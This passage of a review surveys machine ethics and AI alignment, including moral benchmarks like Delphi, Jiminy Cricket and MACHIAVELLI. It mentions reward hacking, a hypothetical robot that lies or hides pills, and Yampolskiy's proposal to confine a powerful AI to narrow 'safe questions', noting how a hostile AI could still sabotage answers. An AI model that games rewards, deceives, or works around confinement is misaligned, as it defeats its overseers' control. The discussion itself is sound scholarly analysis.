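*MoralReason* is unusual in naming its ethical theories. Vishwanath and colleagues found that most RL researchers do not intend to follow a particular theory, and that most do not say who decides what is right. Their review lists a decision-maker for only 14 papers: the designers in four, expert demonstrators in three, teams of humans and machines in three, the system's users in two, and people cooperating with the agent in two.

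Even this list may overstate the role of other people, because it puts the Pac-Man paper by Noothigattu and colleagues under expert demonstrators although the paper's demonstrations were synthetic. When nobody else supplies the ethics, whoever wrote the reward function usually does.

Vishwanath and colleagues worry about "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods built around the moral feelings of their developers. They want researchers to state their ethical assumptions, because others who build on the work may otherwise adopt them unknowingly. Letting users choose is one alternative, though it moves responsibility onto them and may make the system tiresome to use. In a care home, it also isn't clear whether the user is the manager who pays for the pill robot, the nurse who sets it up, or the resident who has to live with it.

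A moral theory would not fully determine the reward function. Two utilitarian designers could still disagree about how many points a resident's distress is worth. But they would know what they were disagreeing about, and a reader could check whether the reward function fits the theory.

### Does a reward make every ethics consequentialist?

A philosopher may object that an agent that maximises reward is a consequentialist, whatever its designers call it. Suppose the pill robot loses 1 point for every lie. If one lie today would save it from telling three next week, it maximises its total by lying today. The designers have turned the duty not to lie into a penalty to minimise, so the robot lies where a strict deontologist would refuse.

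One reply is that a reward can depend on the action as well as its results. Ecoffet and Lehman's deontological scores ignore harm that the agent merely allows, and Tennant and colleagues' deontological reward punishes cheating even when it benefits the agent. An agent trained this way won't lie to prevent other people from lying, because only its own lies affect its reward. This answers part of the objection, but the agent will still tell one lie to avoid telling three others.

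The definition of an ethical policy by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues is better because it allows no violations. The weight serves only to help a learning algorithm find such a policy. But if every policy breaks some norm, the agent goes back to adding rewards and subtracting penalties.

A supervisor or filter makes the calculation unnecessary as long as some permitted action remains, because the agent cannot take a removed action, however large the reward.

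Knoks and Slavkovik's discussion of moral concepts helps to explain why rewards represent some of these concepts more easily than others. "Good" and "bad" come in degrees, allow a neutral middle and depend on the alternatives, while "right" and "wrong" do none of these. Rewards also come in degrees, so they fit "good" and "bad" naturally. To represent "wrong", a designer has to add something, such as a threshold, a ban or a weight so large that nothing can outweigh it.

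Vishwanath and colleagues take the practical view that codified norms make a system deontological even if it optimises a utility function. This is reasonable if the label describes where the ethics came from. A trained policy may not calculate consequences when it acts, and the pill robot does not once its learning is switched off. The objection that such a system is consequentialist is strongest when the term describes how training chose the policy, and in that sense it is mostly correct for weighted rewards.

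*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) tries to keep moral reasoning out of the reward. The agent learns from feedback on particular cases which facts are reasons for which obligations. It then works out its obligations in each situation and pursues its task within them. If the pill robot had learned that a resident's refusal is a reason to leave her alone, and that a dangerous illness is a stronger reason to call a nurse, it could cite the illness to explain the call. The Andersons had a similar aim for GenEth.

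## How is ethical behaviour in machines tested?

A pill robot that cites a resident's illness as its reason for phoning a nurse can still phone at the wrong times. Testing for this requires comparing its behaviour with a standard, and the choice of standard determines what "ethical" means in that test. Under one of the oldest proposals, a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human being.

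### The moral Turing test

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In their 2000 article on artificial moral agents, Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a version in which the conversation is only about morality. A machine passes this *moral Turing test* if judges identify it no more often than they would by guessing.

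A machine can talk well about morality without acting well, so the judge could instead read descriptions of what the person and the machine did. But then the machine might fail by behaving too well. If a tired nurse sometimes snaps at residents and the pill robot never does, the judge could recognise the robot by its patience. Allen and colleagues therefore also described a comparative version, in which the judge picks the one that acted less morally. The machine passes if judges don't pick it more often than the person. If the person behaves badly, the machine can pass while behaving badly too.

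Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject imitation as a standard because a machine could pass by deceiving the judge or by reasoning poorly in a way that looks human. They prefer verification, and argue that designers should build systems whose decisions are transparent and explicitly based on norms, so that people can check them. This approach resembles the model checking of ethical robots.

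Watching a machine's behaviour can't easily rule out rare failures. Suppose a pill robot visits a resident every morning for a year and does nothing wrong. A robot that went wrong at random on 0.8% of mornings, or about three times a year, would still have a 5% chance of a clean year (0.992³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.05). However, a moral Turing test works on any machine, including a large neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

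The moral Turing test is still debated. Bohn defends it in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot discussed it critically in 2024, and Bohn replied in 2025. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* connects the test with reinforcement learning and proposes training agents in small grid worlds. In one of these, the agent learns to balance profit against fair dealing.

Researchers have since run something like the comparative version with language models. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning. Some even preferred it to the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. These results meet the comparative standard. May thinks that researchers who infer moral expertise from them assume too much, since people may simply be responding to plausible-sounding advice. The studies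 also compare what the AI and the humans wrote, which is weak evidence of how either would treat a resident.

### Agreement with experts

A machine can also be tested by comparing its judgements with those of experts, in which case "ethical" means what experts would approve. For a program such as MedEthEx, which learned from ethicists' verdicts, the natural test is whether it agrees with ethicists on new cases.

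The score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts agree with each other. Suppose the pill robot's choices match an ethicist's in 85 of 100 cases. If a second ethicist also matches the first in only 85, the robot has done as well as a human expert, and some of its 15 "errors" may be reasonable opinions. Dropping every disputed case would probably raise the score, but the robot would then be tested only on easy ethical questions. If the ethicist who supplied the training verdicts also marks the test, a high score shows that the program has learned one person's views.

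### Delphi and the opinion of the crowd

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) used the public's moral views as their standard. Their language model, Delphi, judges everyday situations described in a few words. It learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million moral judgements by crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

Delphi handles small changes in wording well. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It labels throwing a metal ball "dangerous" and throwing a meatball "rude".

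Delphi gave the correct judgement on 92.8% of the examples from the collection that were left out of its training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020. GPT-3 had not been trained on the collection, so the comparison was bound to favour Delphi, and it doesn't show how later models would perform. The public sent Delphi more than four million queries. At the test's error rate, about 290,000 of the answers would have been wrong, though the public's questions were probably harder than those in the test.

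"Correct" means agreeing with the crowd. In Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), *A Word on Machine Ethics*, the critics report that three crowd workers judged each example and the majority vote became the right answer. Suppose 60% of people think an act is acceptable. The chance that at least two out of three workers say so is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

The official answer would therefore be the minority view about 35% of the time, so a model could lose marks for correctly predicting what most people think.

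Talat and colleagues also object to the data. Many of the situations came from the discussion site Reddit, and the workers who labelled the underlying datasets were mostly white and American. Some judgements aren't moral ones. Delphi classes drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as "bad", which is sound medical advice, but drinking it doesn't wrong anyone.

Talat and colleagues' deeper objection is to the idea of the test itself. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, which predicts what people believe. Talat and colleagues reply that when a machine outputs "it's wrong", its users are being told what they ought to do, whatever its makers intended. They also argue that people work out their ethics by debating and dissenting from accepted views, a process that an average of present opinion leaves out. A model trained on the opinions of a society that accepted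 slavery could score above 90% on such a test while labelling slavery acceptable.

Both objections seem right, but the first depends partly on how the judgement is presented. "Most of our American annotators would call this rude" is a prediction that a reader can disagree with, whereas "It's rude" leaves out whose opinion it is.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi has pervasive biases and inconsistencies. They compare their method with the philosopher John Rawls's early proposal to find patterns in the moral judgements of many people. Rawls later added principles of justice that could overrule popular beliefs, but Delphi has no equivalent. A high score therefore shows that Delphi can predict a certain group's verdicts on short descriptions, but not that the verdicts are right or that an agent would act on them.

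### Jiminy Cricket

Researchers turned to games to test actions. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) uses 25 text adventures that Infocom made in the 1980s. The player reads a description of a scene, types a command and reads what happens next.

A group of students spent six months learning the games' programming language and reading more than 400,000 lines of code. They marked every line at which something morally relevant happens. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Murder is rated 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An act counts as immoral if it has a bad aspect, even if something else might outweigh it, so stealing a key to free a prisoner is still labelled as theft.

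An agent's immorality score adds up the degree of each harm it does to others in one run. The best existing agent, CALM, used the language model GPT-2 to suggest commands and Q-learning to choose among them. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it an "artificial conscience", a second language model trained on people's moral judgements. If this model rated a command as immoral, they subtracted 10 from the command's Q-score, which in practice banned it. Another version used the students' labels instead of the model's predictions.

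| Agent | Immorality | Percent of game completed | Immorality per percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.75 | 0.88 | 3.12 |
| NAIL (hand-written rules) | 2.59 | 0.88 | 2.96 |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| CALM with conscience | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
| CALM with the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.04 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100 | 0.14 |

The conscience reduced immorality by 39% and hardly affected progress. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, but its figures don't support this. About half of the improvement came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, and in three others the agent with a conscience did slightly more harm than the one without.

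The human expert has by far the worst immorality score, despite taking a route with few unnecessary immoral acts. The games often require bad behaviour, and 17.2% of the actions that earned points on the experts' routes were immoral. An agent that only typed "wait" would get a nearly perfect score for morality, so the last column divides harm by progress. But CALM finished less than 4% of the average game, so the experiment shows little about how a competent player with a conscience would behave.

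Adding up degrees is also a moral choice. Two thefts score 4 and a murder scores 3, so two thefts count as worse than one murder.

### MACHIAVELLI

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, is larger, with 134 text games and more than 572,000 scenes (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, 2025). The player chooses from a list of actions instead of typing commands. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that the same choice in the same scene always has the same result, so researchers can score an action by looking up the labels of the scene that follows.

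The labels cover three kinds of harm:

- *Violations* are acts that break a moral rule, such as deception, stealing or killing. There are 13 types.
- *Disutility* is the number of scenes in which the agent makes other characters worse off.
- *Power* is the agent's gain in money, physical energy, social influence and influence over others' well-being.

The first is roughly deontological and the second roughly consequentialist, although a utilitarian would also consider how much worse off the characters were. Ruining a village counts the same as a minor harm if each takes one scene.

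Mujtaba and colleagues ran several agents on ten of the games, using labels they describe as the combined judgements of experts. They set the random agent's harm score at 100, so an agent that scores 162 commits 62% more violations than the random agent.

| Agent | Percent of points | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| RL, trained only for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
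| RL, trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| RL, steered after training (α = 0.5) | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| Language model told to be ethical | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

The agent trained only to score points scored the highest and did the most harm, which is the trade-off the benchmark was built to reveal. Pan and colleagues' artificial "conscience", which subtracts a penalty during training, removed most of the extra violations and lowered reward by only two percentage points.

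The fourth agent uses Mujtaba and colleagues' own method, which leaves the trained agent alone and mixes its preferences with those of a classifier that predicts harm:

new probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability.

Suppose the pill robot would hide a pill with probability 0.7 and ask again with probability 0.3, while the classifier assigns 0.9 to asking and 0.1 to hiding it. With α = 0.5, the robot hides the pill with probability 0.4 and asks with probability 0.6.

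Mujtaba and colleagues present their method as better than the trained conscience because it leads to fewer violations. But it also loses nearly half of the original agent's points, so on these figures the trained conscience seems to be the better trade-off. The newer method's advantages are that it doesn't require retraining the agent and that a user can aim it at one kind of harm. When steered fully against killing, the agent killed about half as often as the random agent.

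Steering has side effects that a single total can hide. Avoiding killing tended to go with less stealing but more deception and spying, probably because lying is the milder alternative to murder in the games. The researchers also used the same method in reverse to make the agent with a conscience more harmful again.

The language model in these tests was Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023 that played about as well as chance. We can't infer much about later models from its scores.

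### Newer models in the old games

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested much stronger models on the Jiminy Cricket games and based its harm scores on the original labels. Each model played for up to 500 steps, once without help and once with the official hint booklets.

| Model | Progress, no hints (%) | Progress, hints (%) | Harm, no hints | Harm, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
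| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 15.9 | 25.6 |

These are models from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the table is already a historical record.

GPT-5's result isn't directly comparable with CALM's from 2021. Phan and colleagues measured progress by checkpoints in the story instead of points, and CALM played for at most 100 steps from several starting places. When runs differ in length, Phan and colleagues recommend dividing harm by the number of steps. If every run lasted the full time, GPT-5 without hints did about 0.034 units of harm per step and CALM about 0.031. On this rough estimate, models became far better at the games over four years but did no less harm per step.

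Without hints, Grok 4 and o3 got equally far in the games, but Grok 4 did over 60% more harm, so not all of its harm can have been necessary to get that far. With hints, o3 nearly doubled its progress and did slightly less harm than it had without them.

A low score in such a game is only weak evidence of how a model would behave in a care home. A model that robs a character in *Zork I* may be playing along with the story, as a human player would, and one that behaves well there may never have faced anything like a resident who refuses her pill. Mujtaba and colleagues also concede that games don't capture the consequences of real decisions.

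### Right answers for the right reasons

None of these tests measures why a machine did the right thing. In 2026, Julia Haas, who also wrote *Moral Gridworlds*, and colleagues including Bridgers, Manzini and May published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. The paper distinguishes moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Knoks and Slavkovik draw a similar distinction between a right action and a fitting response.

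Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing competence. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning from its training data. That data includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so a model may answer the trolley problem well by repeating existing answers. According to UAB Reporter, the researchers want new questions designed to expose such imitation, and give an example in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother.

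The second obstacle is that moral decisions depend on many considerations, some relevant and some not. A tester can deal with this by changing one detail at a time. May's examples are that lying to one's spouse becomes more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not because it is Monday. The same approach would suit the pill robot:

| Change to the case | Should the robot's choice change? |
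|---|---|
| The pill is a vitamin tablet, not heart medicine | Probably |
| The resident is confused after a fall | Probably |
| It is Tuesday, not Monday | No |
| The nurse words the same question differently | No |

The last row is a problem for language models. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended. A test that used only one format would have missed this and produced a score that seemed reliable.

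For an RL agent, the tester would change the situation instead of the wording. For example, the tester could simulate residents who take their pills faster when the robot is rough, and see whether the robot stays gentle.

The third obstacle is pluralism, because moral standards differ between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Better questions won't remove this obstacle, since a consistent utilitarian and a consistent Kantian could both respond to relevant reasons and still disagree about the same case.

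May does not believe that current AI systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might. Most of the tests that could confirm his judgement have not been built yet.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) criticises existing evaluations for concentrating on whether models match human judgements. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the procedure of a model's moral reasoning as well as its outcome. Evaluating the procedure brings a new difficulty, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer.

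Researchers haven't agreed on how to define moral competence. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, with no mention of reasons. Read literally, this definition could count a robot that dispenses pills on a fixed timetable as morally competent. MINT Lab's overview of the field, *Language Model Moral Competence*, reports that each new test uses its own definition, which leads to different conclusions about what models can do.

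### Why few systems face the same test

Vishwanath and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale in RL research on machine ethics, where very few teams shared a test setting. In their table of examples, ten papers involve an agent moving through a space with conflicting goals, but four of these use the Public Civility Game and come from one team. Two more use Vegan Pac-Man. MACHIAVELLI, which its makers designed for others to use, appears once, under "other".

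Only one kind of example had become common, the fair sharing of resources among several agents. These settings range from foraging games to the distribution of water between communities, and researchers measure whether the community can support all its members. Vishwanath and colleagues doubted that some of the other examples were about ethics, such as one in which an agent learns to play Tetris according to people's preferences about where the colours go.

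Without shared settings, researchers mostly compared their systems with baselines that made no attempt to represent ethics. This can show that the ethical part has an effect. A pill robot that loses points for upsetting residents should upset fewer of them than one without the penalty, and if it doesn't, the designers have made a mistake. But the comparison can't show whether the penalty works better than a simple rule, such as never asking more than twice. Researchers had to try norms of benevolence and a plain ban on eating ghosts in the same game to learn that both make Pac-Man behave the same way.

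Vishwanath and colleagues call systematic benchmarking an open problem. Part of the difficulty is practical, since a method designed for an environment of six squares may not run in a text adventure. The rest is philosophical, because two teams that define ethical behaviour differently could run the same code in the same game and publish opposite results. For example, the regimented agent in the Public Civility Game would get a perfect score on a benchmark that counts broken norms, but it does not meet Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' definition of ethical behaviour.

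## How does machine ethics differ from AI alignment?

Much of the work described so far could also count as research on value alignment, or AI alignment. In their 2024 review, Vishwanath and colleagues admit that machine ethics has no precise position in relation to alignment. A year later, two of the three reviewers, Vishwanath and Slavkovik, tried to define that position. They write that machine ethics researchers embed ethical theories in AI, while alignment researchers develop techniques that make AI behave as people intend. Machine ethics draws mostly on moral philosophy, whereas alignment draws more on political philosophy and the social sciences, which study how people who disagree can live by common rules.

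### The nurse's instruction

Suppose a nurse tells the pill robot to hide a resident's pill in her porridge. A robot with a built-in duty of honesty would refuse, while a robot aligned with its user's intentions would hide the pill. Machine ethics could also lead a robot to hide the pill when nobody in the care home wanted it to, for example if the robot applied Jeremy's utilitarian formula.

The example looks clear only because it takes the nurse's point of view. The resident surely doesn't intend to eat a hidden pill, and many people would side with her. Elsewhere, Vishwanath and Slavkovik define the goal of alignment as agreement with "(shared) human values", and by that standard the obedient robot may not be aligned either.

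RL papers fit the distinction even less well. Most of those in the 2024 review name no ethical theory, so a strict reader would class them as alignment. Vishwanath and Slavkovik cite the Burning Room paper as machine ethics, yet its robot finds out what one person wants and does it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues put "moral value alignment" in their title but define values through norms, much as a deontologist might. Delphi also belongs to both fields, as Vishwanath and Slavkovik acknowledge.

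Some authors combine the two on purpose. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) cites both the Andersons' work on duties and the research priorities that Stuart Russell and colleagues set out for "robust and beneficial" AI. Berberich and Diepold's *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) uses virtue ethics to answer the main worries about alignment. A machine with the virtue of temperance would not want too much of anything, including its own improvement, so it would not turn itself into a superintelligence that threatened people. This only works if the machine is already temperate, and good behaviour in training would not prove that it was.

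Machine ethics and AI alignment are easier to tell apart by what each would count as failure. If a whole society approved of deceiving confused patients, a robot that deceived them would be aligned with that society, but a Kantian could still call it unethical.

### From one label to two

Vishwanath and Slavkovik trace alignment back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we want. As late as 2012, people with this worry still used the name of the older field, machine ethics. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, looked for "a machine ethics" suitable for an AI that rapidly improved itself. They recommended theories in which value depends on people's ideal preferences, roughly what people would want if they were better informed.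 James Moor, who had classified ethical agents, co-edited the book in which their work appeared.

A separate technical agenda soon took shape. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, give a central place to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that listed five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing reward hacking (collecting reward without doing the task properly), supervising capable systems, exploring safely, and coping with unfamiliar conditions. The ruined jigsaw on the six squares is a side effect. An engineer can work on preventing such accidents without a theory of why the jigsaw matters, so people working on this agenda had little reason to read moral philosophy.

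Researchers now disagree about which field contains the other. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) treats "formal machine ethics" as a branch of alignment, with logic, RL and game theory as its methods. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) instead presents human control over AI as a famous problem within machine ethics, with alignment as a related one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) divides value alignment into machine ethics (what the values should be) and control (whether anyone can embed them in an AI). This division misdescribes what machine ethicists have done, because the ethical governor, the consequence engine and the normative supervisor were all attempts to embed values that somebody had already chosen.

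### Yampolskiy's case for safety engineering

The best-known attack on machine ethics from the safety side is *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2013). He argues that ethical norms are not universal, so no ethical code could satisfy humanity as a whole. He adds that a machine could pass the moral Turing test and still act immorally at times, as humans do. He wants machines to be "inherently safe and law abiding" instead of debating right and wrong.

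His alternative treats a powerful AI as a security problem. People would confine it to sealed hardware and ask it only "safe questions", which a human could answer without it. In his example, a scientist has two equally promising cancer cures, each of which takes three years to develop and test, and asks the AI which to try first. The answer fits in a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and a wrong answer would only delay the cure by three years.

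The question isn't perfectly safe, however. If exactly one cure works, choosing by coin toss leads to an average wait of 4.5 years, while a hostile AI that always named the wrong cure would make the wait six years. The hardest challenge Yampolskiy poses is to design safety mechanisms that survive self-improvement. Ideally, each generation of a self-improving system would produce a proof of its safety that outsiders could check.

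His objection about disagreement also applies to his own proposal. Countries have different laws about giving medicine to patients without their consent, and legislators took moral positions when they wrote them. "Safe" needs a definition too, because a robot that never upsets a resident may let her miss her heart medicine. Awad and colleagues similarly write that moral judgement involves honesty, fairness and autonomy as well as safety and minimising harm, and they expect care robots to face trade-offs between such values.

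Yampolskiy's chapter is also milder than its subtitle, *Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach*. It proposes that safety work should supplement the philosophical discussion, and that the experts who vet questions for a confined AI should know the latest developments in machine ethics.

He expanded on the difference in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He said machine ethics tries to build an artificial ethicist that passes judgement on people, while safety engineering treats an AI as a product and checks only whether it meets its specification. A drone makes an ethical decision, he said, if it chooses whom to shoot, but not if it finds possible targets and waits for a human to decide. He also feared that people could never take moral authority back from machines, which they have no way to reward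 or punish.

Muehlhauser replied that the two approaches complement each other. He said safety engineering may be enough for limited systems, but people will need a fully autonomous general intelligence to have the same goals they do, because outside constraints will no longer control it. Yampolskiy agreed that safety engineering works only on systems that are not fully autonomous. He thought that fully autonomous machines could never be safe and that nobody should build them, though he didn't expect to persuade the world.

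Both men thought that constraints would fail against a fully autonomous machine, which narrows their dispute to whether giving it good values could succeed. Yampolskiy and Fox's *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* even bases its version of safety engineering on "maximizing for what humans value", which brings back the question of what humans do value.

### What machine ethics cannot guarantee

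In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Brundage (2014) is less hostile. Brundage accepts that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations, but argues that it can't guarantee such behaviour because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world.

The pill robot illustrates all of these. Its duties may conflict in a way that no moral theory resolves to everyone's satisfaction. If it has three options at each of 30 daily visits, there are about 206 trillion (3³⁰) possible courses of action, too many for it to compare. The resident may also have a second supply of pills in her handbag that the robot doesn't know about.

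Brundage also argues that machine ethics would not be enough to secure good results for society even if researchers solved all its technical problems. For example, a care home might buy perfectly considerate robots and then dismiss half its nurses, which could leave residents lonelier even though no robot had done anything wrong.

This is a weak reason to abandon machine ethics, though a good reason not to rely on it alone. Care homes still train nurses, who can't guarantee ethical behaviour either. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues conclude in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* that there are good initial reasons to pursue the field, as long as people consider and manage its risks. Alignment has the same limits, since a robot that knows exactly what residents want can still be unaware of the handbag.

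### Gabriel and the search for fair principles

Yampolskiy took moral disagreement as a reason to avoid machine ethics, while the philosopher Iason Gabriel took it as the starting point for alignment. In a 2020 article that Vishwanath and Slavkovik quote, Gabriel argues that the task is to find a way of choosing principles that suits a world in which people have "a variety of reasonable and contrasting beliefs about value", rather than to identify the true moral theory and build it into machines.

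Gabriel looks to political theory for ways to do this. People could look for an *overlapping consensus*, a set of principles they all accept for different reasons. A Kantian may oppose hiding pills because it is deceitful, a utilitarian because residents who found out would stop trusting the staff, and a religious believer because her faith forbids lying. They can agree on a rule for the robot without settling which of them is right. Gabriel also discusses human rights as a possible source of shared principles.

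People could also choose the robot's rules from behind John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, without knowing whether they would be the resident, the nurse, the owner of the care home or the resident's daughter. Anyone who might turn out to be the resident has a strong reason to protect the resident's right to refuse. Alternatively, people could settle the rules democratically, although the residents would probably want some protection against being outvoted by their relatives.

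A critic can object that choosing a procedure still requires a moral judgment. Rawls's veil of ignorance belongs to a particular theory of justice, and someone who thinks rules should come from scripture or medical experts will not consider it neutral. Different procedures may also give different answers. But people with different values often accept the same election or court, so it may be easier to agree on a procedure than on a moral theory.

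Gabriel's approach changes what "ethical" means. In GenEth, a principle is good if it fits ethicists' verdicts. Gabriel also cares how people chose the principle, so a correct moral theory that a company imposed on everyone would not satisfy him.

### Learning from human feedback

The technique most associated with alignment is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In a common version for language models, it has four steps:

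1. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict how a text continues.
2. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a human rater picks the better one.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give higher scores to answers that raters prefer.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores.

Vishwanath and Slavkovik are too generous when they describe this as value alignment through overlapping consensus. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about hiding pills, and 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B. A's score under the Bradley–Terry formula is higher than B's by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. A model that only maximised the score would always give answer A, so the 40 raters would have no influence on the result.

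Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard form, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(score difference / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the odds start even, β is 0.1 and the score difference is about 0.4, the model gives answer A about 98% of the time after training. A consensus in Gabriel's sense would need principles that both groups could accept, and nobody has asked the raters about principles.

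"Ethical" in RLHF therefore means whatever the raters tend to approve of, as it does for Delphi. The raters are not a representative sample of humanity. Long Ouyang and colleagues, who used RLHF on GPT-3 in 2022, acknowledged that they had aligned it to the preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than to broader human values (quoted in Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*).

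Smart and colleagues read 94 influential alignment papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82%, while 9% based values on principles. In 91%, the researchers didn't say which people's values the AI should follow.

These figures need some caution. Smart and colleagues collected papers that cite at least one of four well-known works on training models with human preferences, so their sample was likely to contain many papers that use preferences. The annotators also found some questions hard to judge. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was only 0.22 on whether a paper defined value and 0.47 on whether it used preferences or principles. Smart and colleagues also report that 29 papers gave the number of raters and that 77% of the papers with human raters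 did not. These two figures can't both be right, because they would require about 126 papers with human raters in a sample of 94.

### Specifications in plain language

Raters need to know what counts as a good answer, so developers write down what they want. Many of the papers that Smart and colleagues read adopt a formula from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. A machine ethicist would recognise these aims as similar to Ross's duties of beneficence, fidelity and non-maleficence, and they can conflict just as his duties can. W.D. used explicit weights to resolve such conflicts. In RLHF the raters balance the aims case by case, and nobody can inspect the finished model to find how much weight each aim carries.

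Companies have since published much longer documents. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions by source, so OpenAI's rules generally override those of a business that uses the model, which override the user's. The first version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from 2023, drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In Anthropic's original method, *Constitutional AI*, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and then a model, instead of a human rater, picks the answer that fits them better.

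These documents resemble top-down machine ethics, since people state the principles in advance. OpenAI's ranking is a little like the ranked concerns of the unmanned aircraft. But the model learns to follow the text from examples and rewards, so the approach is a hybrid. Because the documents are in plain English, developers can't search them automatically for conflicts, as they can with SLEEC rules, or produce the proofs that Bringsjord and colleagues wanted. However, they can use words such as "respect" and "reasonable" without defining them, and a language model can apply these words to cases that no programmer foresaw, though not always as the writers meant.

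Outsiders have few ways to check the result of alignment. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives based on the company's claim that Constitutional AI is aligned with values, although nobody had independently evaluated that claim.

### What each field finds missing in the other

Vishwanath and Slavkovik call alignment's connection with ethics "rather weak". They object that alignment researchers have to decide whose values count, that values change faster than developers can retrain models, and that international politics can upset any consensus. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) also says that technical work on alignment often ignores normative questions. Vishwanath and Slavkovik criticise machine ethics too, for having no agreed theory and for testing many of its learning agents only on toy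 problems. They think neither field is close to securing ethical behaviour.

Ren and colleagues ask whether machine ethics tests measure anything that wouldn't improve anyway as AI gets better. They call it *safetywashing* when general progress in AI is presented as progress in safety. If every larger model scores higher on an ethics test because it understands the questions better, the scores are weak evidence of progress in ethics research. They find that some areas of machine ethics avoid this problem. They dismiss the usual arguments for and against the field, including the one about cultural disagreement, as unhelpful for deciding whether it is worth working on.

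The evidence on how much machine ethics and AI alignment interact is indirect, because the available studies compare AI safety with AI ethics as a whole. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to rate how far each of 3,555 AI safety and AI ethics papers engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. The ethics papers all come from two conferences, one of which specialises in fairness, accountability and transparency, so the result may be weak evidence about machine ethics in particular.

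Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. "Machine ethics" was one of their 102 search terms for ethics. A chain of at most five collaborations linked 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each camp, compared with 21.5% if the camp labels had been random. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was even lower, at 15.0%, so part of the apparent gap may come from ethics researchers working in small, scattered groups.

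Neither study counted citations between machine ethics and alignment. Ji et al.'s alignment survey cites the machine ethics surveys by Yu et al., Winfield et al. and Tolmeijer et al., but one bibliography isn't enough to tell how common such citations are.
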